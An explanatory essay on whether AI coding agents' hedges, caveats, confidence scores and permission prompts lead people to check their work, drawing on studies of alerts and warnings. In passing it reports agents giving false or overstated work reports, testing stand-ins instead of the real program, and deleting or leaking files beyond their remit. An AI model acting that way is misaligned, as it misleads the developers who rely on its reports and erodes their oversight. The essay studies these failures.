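# Does an AI Agent's Stated Uncertainty Change How People Check Its Work?

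## What agents say about their doubts, and how checking is measured

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps, such as changing code or compiling a research report, and hands back the result. It usually adds a written account of the work, which sometimes says what the agent did not test, where it guessed, or how likely the result is to be right. Designers include these statements of uncertainty so that people will look harder at the parts most likely to be wrong. Experiments can test whether people do so, but the answer depends a good deal on what the experimenter counts as checking.

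Suppose a company asks a coding agent to change its billing module. The agent edits the code, runs the automated tests, and reports that they pass but that it did not check refunds. A developer must then decide whether to accept the change. If the developer accepts it and the refund code is broken, customers who return goods won't get their money back.

### The forms of expressed doubt

The sentence about refunds is a caveat, a statement of what the agent assumed, left out or did not test. The agent could instead have expressed doubt about the change with a hedge, which is wording that weakens a claim, as in "refunds should still work". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the idea to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that membership of a category is a matter of degree and that some words make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. Hedges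 also let speakers show how firmly they commit to what they assert.

A confidence score puts the doubt on a scale, for example "82% likely to be correct". Designers can replace the percentage with a label such as "low confidence", one of the formats that *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compares. A flag marks a particular line, claim or step. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson flagged single words by colouring those in a chatbot's answer to which the underlying model had assigned a low probability. These flags show doubt about the choice of a word, which may not mean doubt about the fact.

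The developer reviewing the billing change can't tell from an overall score of 82% which part to check. A flag marks a specific line, and the caveat identifies an untested behaviour that the developer can write a test for.

Disclaimers and permission prompts can look like statements of uncertainty, but they serve different purposes. A disclaimer is a notice, the same on every output, that AI can make mistakes. Bo and colleagues used one that began "Remember to verify this information". A disclaimer may prompt people to check, but it cannot help them tell good work from bad because it appears on both. With a permission prompt, the agent asks the user to approve an action before taking it. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, for instance, recommends a mode for version-controlled folders that combines write access with "on-request" approvals. These prompts concern what the agent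 may do, so an agent can ask permission for a step that is certain to work and make a doubtful edit without asking.

In the billing report, the agent also states without any doubt that the tests pass, which may mislead more than the caveat helps. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), researchers inspected every failed run. In 75.3% of them, the agent had either not checked the path a user would take or had tested a helper or stand-in instead. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, add that when an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. The developer must then check whether the tests capture what the company wanted.

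Developers also can't count on an agent to state its caveats. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of disputed claims, most overstated what the work had achieved. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it only against a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. It told the user that the plugin "should start normally". The user tried it immediately and it hung. The agent hedged with "should" but left out the useful caveat that it had not tested the plugin in the real program.

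Outright pretence seems to be less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small repositories built to tempt agents with a shortcut that looks like finished work. In 12 runs each, most of the 14 agent configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. Earlier language models hedged little, according to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), but present agents can often supply the facts missing from their reports when asked. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents 4,799 questions about the state of their work on 37 coding tasks. The agents answered 93.6% correctly, while a language model that had read only their reports answered 52.0% correctly.

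Much of that gap came from matters that the reports mentioned in too little detail to be useful. Adding a bare mention did not detectably improve the score, while adding supporting evidence raised it by about 19 percentage points. The readers were models, so the result is about what reports contain, not how people use them. Still, it suggests that "did not check refunds" is less useful than a caveat that names the kind of refund and the function that handles it.

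### From noticing to correcting

The caveat prevents the billing error only if the developer notices the caveat, inspects the refund code, detects the error and corrects it. Researchers who study warnings use longer versions of this chain. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) summarises their standard model, in which users must notice a warning, comprehend it, believe it, feel motivated to heed it and then act. Cranor (2008), in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, adapted that model to computer security and added that people must keep their attention on a message long enough to process it. The four-step version above leaves out the states of mind and keeps the steps a researcher can record.

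| Link | In the billing case | Usual measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer reads the sentence about refunds | Gaze, or recall afterwards | Whether the developer understood it |
| Inspect | The developer opens the refund code or runs a refund | Clicks, searches, test runs | Whether the check could reveal the error |
| Detect | The developer sees that the refund did not reduce the bill | Errors found | Whether the developer can repair them |
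| Correct | The developer repairs the code and tests it again | Accuracy of the final work | Which link failed, if the work is still wrong |

Gaze is good evidence that someone overlooked a signal. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study of secure websites in which most users never looked for the browser's lock icon. But gaze is poor evidence of what people do after noticing a signal. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded the eye movements of 36 people working with a coding agent and found no pattern that reliably separated the tasks in which people fixed a defect from those in which they missed it.

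Their experiment shows how much can go wrong between inspecting work and correcting it. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that passes the visible checks. In one of these, which matches the billing case, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing cancelled charges would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

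Participants made 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. They checked beyond the required minimum in 65 attempts, examined a risk tied to the task's requirements in 40, produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35, recognised the defect in 30, and fixed it in 28. Two of the 28 fixes came by another route, such as reading through the code. A researcher who counted only test runs and similar actions would have reported checking in 92% of attempts, although participants fixed the defect in 39%.

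The largest drop-off was between participants who checked something and those who checked the right thing. Participants had already read that the visible checks covered only basic functionality, which is similar to the information in a disclaimer. A caveat that named refunds would address this drop-off directly, but Dissanayake and colleagues did not test one.

Many studies ask people how much they trust the AI, but a trust rating measures none of the four links. It records an attitude, which can be the same whether or not someone has read a warning. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, points out that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

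Other self-reports have the same weakness. When users say that they check AI output, that does not show what they checked. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who had missed a silent defect rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. In *The Transparency Trap*, an exploratory survey of 52 people by Todkar (2026), respondents rated how much a disclaimer had influenced them at 3.12 out of 5 when the page showed no disclaimer, and at between 3.23 and 3.40 when it did. The survey is small, but respondents reported almost as much influence without a disclaimer as with one, so the question does not measure whether they noticed it.

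### Why less agreement does not mean more checking

Studies commonly find that people agree with an AI less often once it expresses doubt. Less agreement does not necessarily show caution, because people may be rejecting outputs that were right, so right and wrong outputs have to be counted separately. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, under-reliance is rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

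The table below uses invented numbers for illustration. An agent produces 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and a user accepts 90% of right and wrong outputs alike. The agent then adds a hedge to every output. In the middle column, the hedge makes the user warier, and acceptance of both kinds of output drops to 70%. In the last column, the user responds to the hedge by checking the outputs, though imperfectly.

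| | No hedge | Hedge, general wariness | Hedge, followed by checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 72 | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 18 | 14 | 2 |
| Agreement (of 100) | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Over-reliance | 18/20 = 90% | 14/20 = 70% | 2/20 = 10% |
| Under-reliance | 8/80 = 10% | 24/80 = 30% | 12/80 = 15% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 62 | 86 |

Agreement falls by 20 points in both hedged columns, but the user's decisions become much better in one and worse in the other. Over-reliance also falls in both, so neither measure alone shows whether decisions improved.

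Through general wariness, the user here rejects four more wrong outputs but also sixteen more right ones. That can be worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may well be true for a billing system, but it is still not verification. In general, if a share *w* of outputs is wrong and the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs both fall by *d*, the user gains *dw* in correct rejections and loses *d*(1 − *w*) in correct acceptances. The net change in the share of correct decisions is *d*(2*w* − 1), which is positive only if more than half of the outputs are wrong.

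Bo and colleagues' results were close to the middle column. Their 400 participants answered difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, then saw a chatbot's advice, which was right about half the time, and answered again. Highlighting uncertain words cut acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 38%. Acceptance of right advice also fell, from 66% to 52%, and the ratio of right-advice to wrong-advice acceptance, used as a measure of appropriate reliance, rose from 1.17 to 1.35. Neither of these last two changes was statistically significant.

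The instructions asked participants not to consult outside sources. They could reread the question and think again, but they were not allowed to run a test. Highlighting also made them spend longer on the advice and rate it as less accurate. Anyone who had not read the instructions could easily mistake the longer times, lower ratings and reduced agreement for signs of verification.

Those acceptance rates leave out every case in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice, because the agreement may be coincidence. Raees and Papangelis found this approach in 10 of their 22 studies. It works poorly for agents because a developer who hands over a billing change usually has no version of their own to compare. That leaves only the plain rates in the table, which do not distinguish a developer who found the refund error from one who rejected the change on a hunch. To tell the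 two apart, a study also needs a log of what the developer did.

### Four views of what stated doubt does

One view is that people who learn where a system is unsure take more care there, and so rely on it more sensibly. A second is that users stop reading warnings because of habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. A third is that the danger lies in the system's confidence, which people adopt instead of forming their own judgement. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of seeking and weighing other information. A fourth is that the problem is the time and effort checking takes, so checks should be made easier or compulsory. OpenAI's *Codex system card* reports that the company took a step towards easier checks by training Codex to cite terminal logs and files, so that users can validate its work.

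The disagreement depends partly on how accurate the flags are, since a developer who opens ten flagged lines and finds nine of them sound has some reason to skip the eleventh. It also depends on how the doubt is displayed, because a percentage, a hedge and a caveat about refunds warrant different responses. Much of the evidence comes from short studies. Half of the participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues finished in under ten minutes, having seen four pieces of advice. The four views differ on whether such results hold for a developer who reviews an agent's work every day and can run the code.

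## The view that stated uncertainty makes people more careful

People who hold this view argue that readers can't tell an AI's guesses from the answers it worked out, because it writes both in the same fluent prose. The developer reviewing the billing change can read the agent's whole report and still not know whether it guessed at the refund logic. The agent often has some internal evidence of whether it guessed. If it shared that evidence, the developer could accept the sound parts and check the doubtful ones closely, even if the agent were sometimes wrong. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* cites Yona and colleagues for a 2026 version of the argument, that users can build trust on imperfect knowledge as long as the system communicates its uncertainty honestly.

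On this view, people will inspect doubtful work more closely and leave sound work alone, so a fall in total checking can support the view.

### How well people judge answers unaided

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge a language model's answers from its prose alone. Participants saw multiple-choice or trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right, and the researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from those probabilities.

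The researchers scored the models' confidence and the participants' estimates by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the participants scored about 0.6. The models therefore had usable information about their own errors, but little of it was reflected in the participants' estimates. Participants also overestimated the accuracy of the models answering the multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, which is worrying for anyone who reads long agent reports.

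People can miss an error even when it looks odd. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business, using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on a language model. The better vehicle had more cargo space for its length. For the last pair, the AI tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task called for seats down. Users of the ordinary engine chose correctly 93% of the time on that pair, compared with 47% for users of the AI tool. The researchers noted in an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), that the false figure was abnormally small, yet nobody who received it asked again. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally.

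Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are still more confident than accurate on average, and that the gap is wider on hard tasks. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Readers don't make up for this by routinely checking. In a user study of AI chat systems, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on every platform.

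### Hedges on medical answers

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is a common starting point for research on what happens when an AI expresses doubt. The researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles. They chose questions that most people could not answer from memory, and participants could use any source they liked. One group worked without AI. Everyone else saw answers, with links to sources, from a fictional AI search engine. The answers were lightly edited text from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong.

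The three groups with AI differed only in the hedges they saw. One group saw no hedges. In another, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, and participants could not become more accurate simply by rejecting hedged answers.

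| | AI, no hedge | AI, first-person hedge | AI, impersonal hedge | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Correct where the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
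| Correct where the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Said they had searched the web | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9%* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw AI answers without hedges. The two rows that separate right from wrong AI answers come from an exploratory analysis.

The first-person hedge lowered agreement by six points and raised accuracy by nine. As the view predicts, the gain came from questions the AI got wrong, and accuracy on the questions it got right hardly changed. But people still relied on the AI far too much. When it was wrong, people who saw first-person hedges were much less accurate than people who had no AI.

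Kim and colleagues conclude that the first-person hedge had the stronger effect, but their evidence for this is mixed. Only the first-person hedge differed significantly from no hedge. When they compared the two hedges directly, they found no significant difference in agreement, confidence or accuracy, but people were significantly less willing to use the system with the first-person hedge (an average of 2.91 out of 5) than with the impersonal one (3.36). Within the groups, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on agreement, which fell from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones. With the first-person hedge, it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%.

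Participants did interpret the two wordings differently. About 21% of those who saw the first-person hedge attributed it to the AI system's own limits, compared with 7% of those who saw the impersonal one. The second group more often attributed the hedge to conflicting sources or a hard question.

### Whether participants checked more or only agreed less

Participants clearly agreed with the AI less when it hedged, but the evidence that they also checked more is weak. Kim and colleagues logged clicks on the source links and asked people after each question what they had based their answer on. Neither clicks nor reported web searches differed significantly among the three groups with AI, and raw click rates were 31% to 35%.

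Comparing hedged with unhedged answers within each group gives this view slightly more support. People who saw first-person hedges said they had searched the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, a significant difference, but their logged clicks did not rise. People who saw impersonal hedges spent longer on hedged answers (2.23 minutes, compared with 1.84 for unhedged ones) but clicked on links at almost the same rate, and 50 of the 94 never clicked on a link. When asked afterwards, 11 of the 186 people in the hedged groups wrote that the system's uncertainty had led them to check its links, and 13 wrote that it had led them to search for themselves.

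The accuracy figures are an indirect test of this view. When half of an AI's answers are wrong, rejecting more of them indiscriminately doesn't improve accuracy on average, so general wariness doesn't explain the nine-point gain from the first-person hedge. Participants probably had better reasons for the answers they rejected, since they could search, read the sources or use what they already knew.

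However, the gain was not concentrated in the hedged answers. The first-person group was 75.7% accurate on hedged answers and 73.6% accurate on unhedged ones, which is not a significant difference. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% where the AI was wrong and lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% where the AI was right. That is close to what would happen if hedges only made people warier of the AI's answers.

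Perhaps the first-person hedges put people on their guard for the whole session. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people who saw these hedges on other answers were correct 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. These figures come from separate statistical models and different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, the hedges made people somewhat more careful overall, but did not focus that care on the hedged answers.

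### What later experiments repeated

Other studies have also found that people accept fewer answers when an AI expresses uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and 96% relied on one that began "I am certain it's". In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), when researchers added hedges only to an AI's wrong turns, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, but misplaced hedges also lowered acceptance of correct turns.

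The evidence that stated uncertainty improves accuracy is weaker. The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested did not significantly improve appropriate reliance, and Steyvers and colleagues found no gain in accuracy.

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to write explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. Each step down in stated confidence lowered people's estimates of the chance that the answer was right. The researchers then used the participants' responses to simulate a system whose wording matched its internal confidence, *p*. They set two thresholds and kept only responses to explanations that said "not sure" when *p* was below the lower threshold, "somewhat sure" when it was between the two, or "sure" when it was above the upper one.

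Among the responses that remained, people's estimates were much closer to the models' real accuracy than they had been with the default explanations. People also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant used a system that produced only matched wording. They saw mismatched wording too, so they had no chance to learn that hedges were informative. People who used a system with matched wording for weeks might respond more strongly.

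Even with matched wording, participants did not answer the multiple-choice questions any more accurately. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but most lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could search the web, which may be why their accuracy rose. An honest statement of uncertainty seems to improve people's decisions only when they have other evidence to consult.

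### Coloured figures in search answers

Spatharioti and colleagues let people act on doubt by querying the search tool again. Their second experiment gave 120 people the same kind of SUV comparison and three versions of the AI tool. One version showed plain text. Another highlighted in red any measurement the model had given a probability of 50% or less. The third used the same red marks and highlighted the other measurements in green. Each participant made three choices. On the last one, the tool's first response often contained a false figure, which the highlighted versions marked in red.

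On that last choice, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green. The researchers used the query log to trace where the difference came from. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison at once, they counted how many then asked a meaningful follow-up question.

| | Easy choice, opening answer usually right | Hard choice, opening answer often wrong |
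|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 of 19 (11%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Highlighted figures | 5 of 24 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

People who saw highlighting followed up more than twice as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right, while people who saw plain text followed up no more often. This supports the view more strongly than a fall in agreement would, because the log shows people checking, mainly on the doubtful answer, and more people then made the right choice. A questionnaire about trust would have missed the effect, since average reliability ratings were 4.1 out of 5 with plain text, 4.0 with red and green, and 3.8 with red only, and neither version with highlighting differed significantly from plain text.

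The study's design gave highlighting a good chance to succeed. The researchers had supplied the model with the true measurements for every query except the first one about the hard choice, so asking again was quick and usually produced the right figures. Even so, 16 of the 31 people with highlighting did not follow up on the hard choice. A developer who asks an agent to recheck its refund code can't count on asking again to be as quick or reliable.

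### Confidence displays for pilots and drivers

Human-factors researchers tested similar displays well before language models were in common use. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied an automated aid that helps pilots detect and handle in-flight icing. They argued that pilots who know only such an aid's overall reliability will find it hard to decide whether to follow its advice in a particular case. A disclaimer leaves users with the same difficulty.

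Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew the aid's overall reliability, and the other half received continual updates on its confidence. Pilots with the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, in which a wing loses lift. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and when their first response to the ice did not work, they were more likely to reverse it. Such a reversal is closer to the correcting step in the billing example than a lower trust rating is. The pilots had evidence besides the aid's advice, because they could see how the aircraft responded.

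*Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) reports a comparable trial with 59 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group saw a seven-bar display of how well the car could cope, and the other did not. Drivers with the display trusted the car less and took control faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking at things other than the road. The display allowed them to look away while the car was coping and respond quickly when it was not. Measuring only the time spent watching the road would therefore have wrongly suggested that the display made people careless.

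In these trials, trained pilots and ordinary drivers acted on a machine's confidence and did better than people who lacked that information. But the operator of a stalling aircraft or a car losing its way in snow gets signs of trouble at once. A defect in refund code may show no signs until a customer complains, so a developer who doesn't check the code because the confidence score is high could remain wrong for much longer.

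### Less acceptance without more inspection

The main objection to this view is that most experiments with language models show that people accept less of a model's output when it states uncertainty, but few show that they inspect it more. This is partly because some experiments, including those by Steyvers and colleagues and by Bo and colleagues, restricted what people could look up. Such experiments cannot show whether a hedge leads people to check, so they are not evidence against the view.

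The objection applies more strongly to the experiment by Kim and colleagues, whose participants were free to check. The search engine's answers included links, and people without AI searched the web for nearly every question, so participants evidently knew how to find evidence. Yet participants who saw first-person hedges reported a web search for only 27% of questions.

Several features of the SUV experiment could explain why its outcome was different. Each red mark picked out one number, which the user could check with a single new query, whereas a hedge in the medical experiment covered a whole answer, and checking it could mean reading several web pages. The red marks also tended to fall on false figures. The medical hedges were placed at random, so a person who checked a hedged answer would find it correct half the time. Neither team varied these features separately, so it is unclear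 which of them made people check.

Supporters can reply that accepting fewer wrong outputs is worthwhile even if nobody inspects anything. This argument is strongest for yes-or-no questions, because a person who rejects a wrong "yes" has the right answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their format cannot show how people would respond to hedges in more complex tasks, such as writing an article or planning a trip. They also advise regulators against blanket requirements on how AI systems express uncertainty until there is more research. Rejection alone achieves much less in agent work than in a quiz, because a developer who rejects the billing change on a hunch still has no working refunds and doesn't know what to ask the agent to fix.

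## The view that repeated warnings stop being read

Participants in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment saw four hedges each, and the people comparing SUVs made three choices. A developer who works with a coding agent every day could see hundreds of caveats in a few months. People who hold the second view can accept that a statement of doubt makes someone check more carefully the first few times. They argue that the effect wears off because most caveats are about work that turns out to be fine, and that the developer eventually approves the billing change without reading the line about refunds.

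### How a response wears out

Suppose the agent reports that it did not test refunds. The developer spends ten minutes reading the refund code and finds nothing wrong. Checking the next two caveats brings the total to half an hour and also finds no defects, so the developer begins to skim the code, then reads only the caveats, then scrolls past them. When a caveat finally concerns a real defect, the developer scrolls past it out of habit, without considering whether to check it.

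Much of the research on this process comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about the drugs they prescribe. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, quotes a definition of "alert fatigue" as doctors' declining response to a type of alert they see repeatedly. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a large volume of alerts moves clinicians from analytical thinking to quick rules of thumb. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that false alarms lead clinicians to override alerts automatically, so they also miss the ones that could have prevented harm.

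The review of allergy alerts adds that fatigue with one type of alert may spread to others. If the same is true of agents' warnings, a fixed disclaimer under every report could weaken people's response to a useful caveat above it.

Habituation can look like good sense to an observer. A developer who has learned that an agent's caveats about refunds are nearly always harmless may skip them on purpose but would still stop at a caveat about deleted customer records. A habituated developer would miss that caveat too. Approval rates don't distinguish these two developers, so the most useful evidence is what people do when a warning is true.

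### Browser warnings

Web browsers provided some of the largest data sets on repeated warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013. Each warning filled the page, and the user could leave or click through to the site. Malware warnings were for sites that could infect the computer, and phishing warnings were for sites that trick people into giving away information such as passwords. SSL warnings meant that the browser could not verify a site's identity, which can result from an attack or a badly configured server.

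| Warning | Users clicked through in Firefox | Users clicked through in Chrome | Was the danger real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% | Nearly always |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% | Nearly always |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% | Often unclear, with many likely false alarms |

Most users heeded the warnings that were nearly always true. Akhawe and Felt concluded that security warnings can work, though many earlier laboratory studies had suggested otherwise. In one of those studies, 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through an SSL warning without reading it, and only one person could later say what it was about.

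The better evidence for habituation is in the SSL figures. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site and didn't repeat the warning, while Chrome repeated it at every visit. Akhawe and Felt suggest that Chrome's users may have paid less attention to each warning because they saw more of them. But the browsers' click-through rates aren't directly comparable. Someone who turned back from one site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behavior. Chrome also didn't let users bypass warnings on some important sites, which could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

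A comparison within Chrome avoids these problems. Users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an unrecognised certificate issuer, the most common type, but 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate, which made up less than a fifth of the total. Akhawe and Felt suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because the site used to work, whereas a site with an unrecognised issuer triggers the warning every time. This is consistent with habituation, although the two warnings also describe different risks.

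Repetition is only part of the explanation for high click-through rates. Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) note in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* that better designs had since raised the share of people who heed warnings, even though many still did not understand them. People can also heed a warning without verifying it, because they can stay safe by leaving the page. Users opened Chrome's further explanation for only 1.6% of SSL warnings.

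### Drug alerts

Doctors see alerts about allergies, drug interactions and doses as they write prescriptions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Clinicians who later examined the cases judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Doctors often explained that the patient had tolerated the drug before, or that they would monitor the patient.

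One of the 23 studies, by Nanji and colleagues, shows how little we can learn from an override rate alone. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers did not judge appropriate.

| Type of alert | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
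| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, although overriding was usually reasonable for the allergy alerts and seldom reasonable for the kidney alerts. Habituation would produce this pattern, because a habitual response no longer depends on what the alert is about. But the clinicians overrode far fewer of the alerts about duplicate drugs, so they were still responding to something in the alerts, even if it was a poor guide to which ones mattered.

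Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for harm, and all five found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

Hospital alerts also meet the condition that the signal seldom precedes trouble. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the system classed as "very severe". Pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in 3.2% of cases. A single combination of blood thinners produced almost half of the alerts.

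The evidence that doctors respond less to alerts over time is weaker. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two academic medical centres in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The rise was small, and the rate was already very high in 2004. Doctors may have grown used to the alerts before the study began, or they may never have found them useful.

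### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the largest published figures on how people respond to prompts from a coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, asks the user before running many commands. Users approve 97% of these prompts, and 62% of users have either switched prompts off at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer.

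An approval rate of 97% doesn't show that people have stopped reading. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of them, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern routine commands. The company therefore also tested whether people would refuse a command they clearly should. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

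Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence for habituation to prompts from an agent, because the commands were as dangerous late in the session as they were early. But repetition during the session can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Some testers may have brought the habit from their own work. Others may not have understood the command or cared what happened on a computer that wasn't theirs.

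Testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% could be because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so are more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the timing of the dangerous command at random. It also published the figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise how poorly people review prompts.

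The results apply only partly to caveats, because a permission prompt is not a statement of doubt. A user who approves hundreds of prompts therefore learns nothing about whether to ignore an agent's report that it did not test refunds.

Caveats might be even easier to ignore than prompts, because a user can scroll past a caveat in a report but must answer a prompt before the agent continues. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment by Egelman and colleagues in which people received fake shopping emails that linked to phishing sites. Nobody who saw Firefox's warning, which required a response, fell for the attack. Among people who saw Internet Explorer's warnings, 45% fell for it when the warning required a response, and 90% did when the warning didn't interrupt them.

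### Why users stop reading prompts

Several studies from 2026 suggest that repetition combines with other causes to make people stop reading warnings. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. About 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

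Others gave reasons that have little to do with habit. One person felt clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. Another said that with three hours to deliver work, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Someone in that position would skip even a warning they had never seen before. Trust also matters, since 32% of survey respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably.

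These are self-reports, and the share of people who say they read prompts carefully is probably higher than the share who do. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. In most cases where the agent went beyond what it should have done, a person had explicitly approved the action at the time.

Sometimes reading the prompt would not have helped. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, for instance by deleting or leaking them. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user has to open the file to find out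 what it will do.

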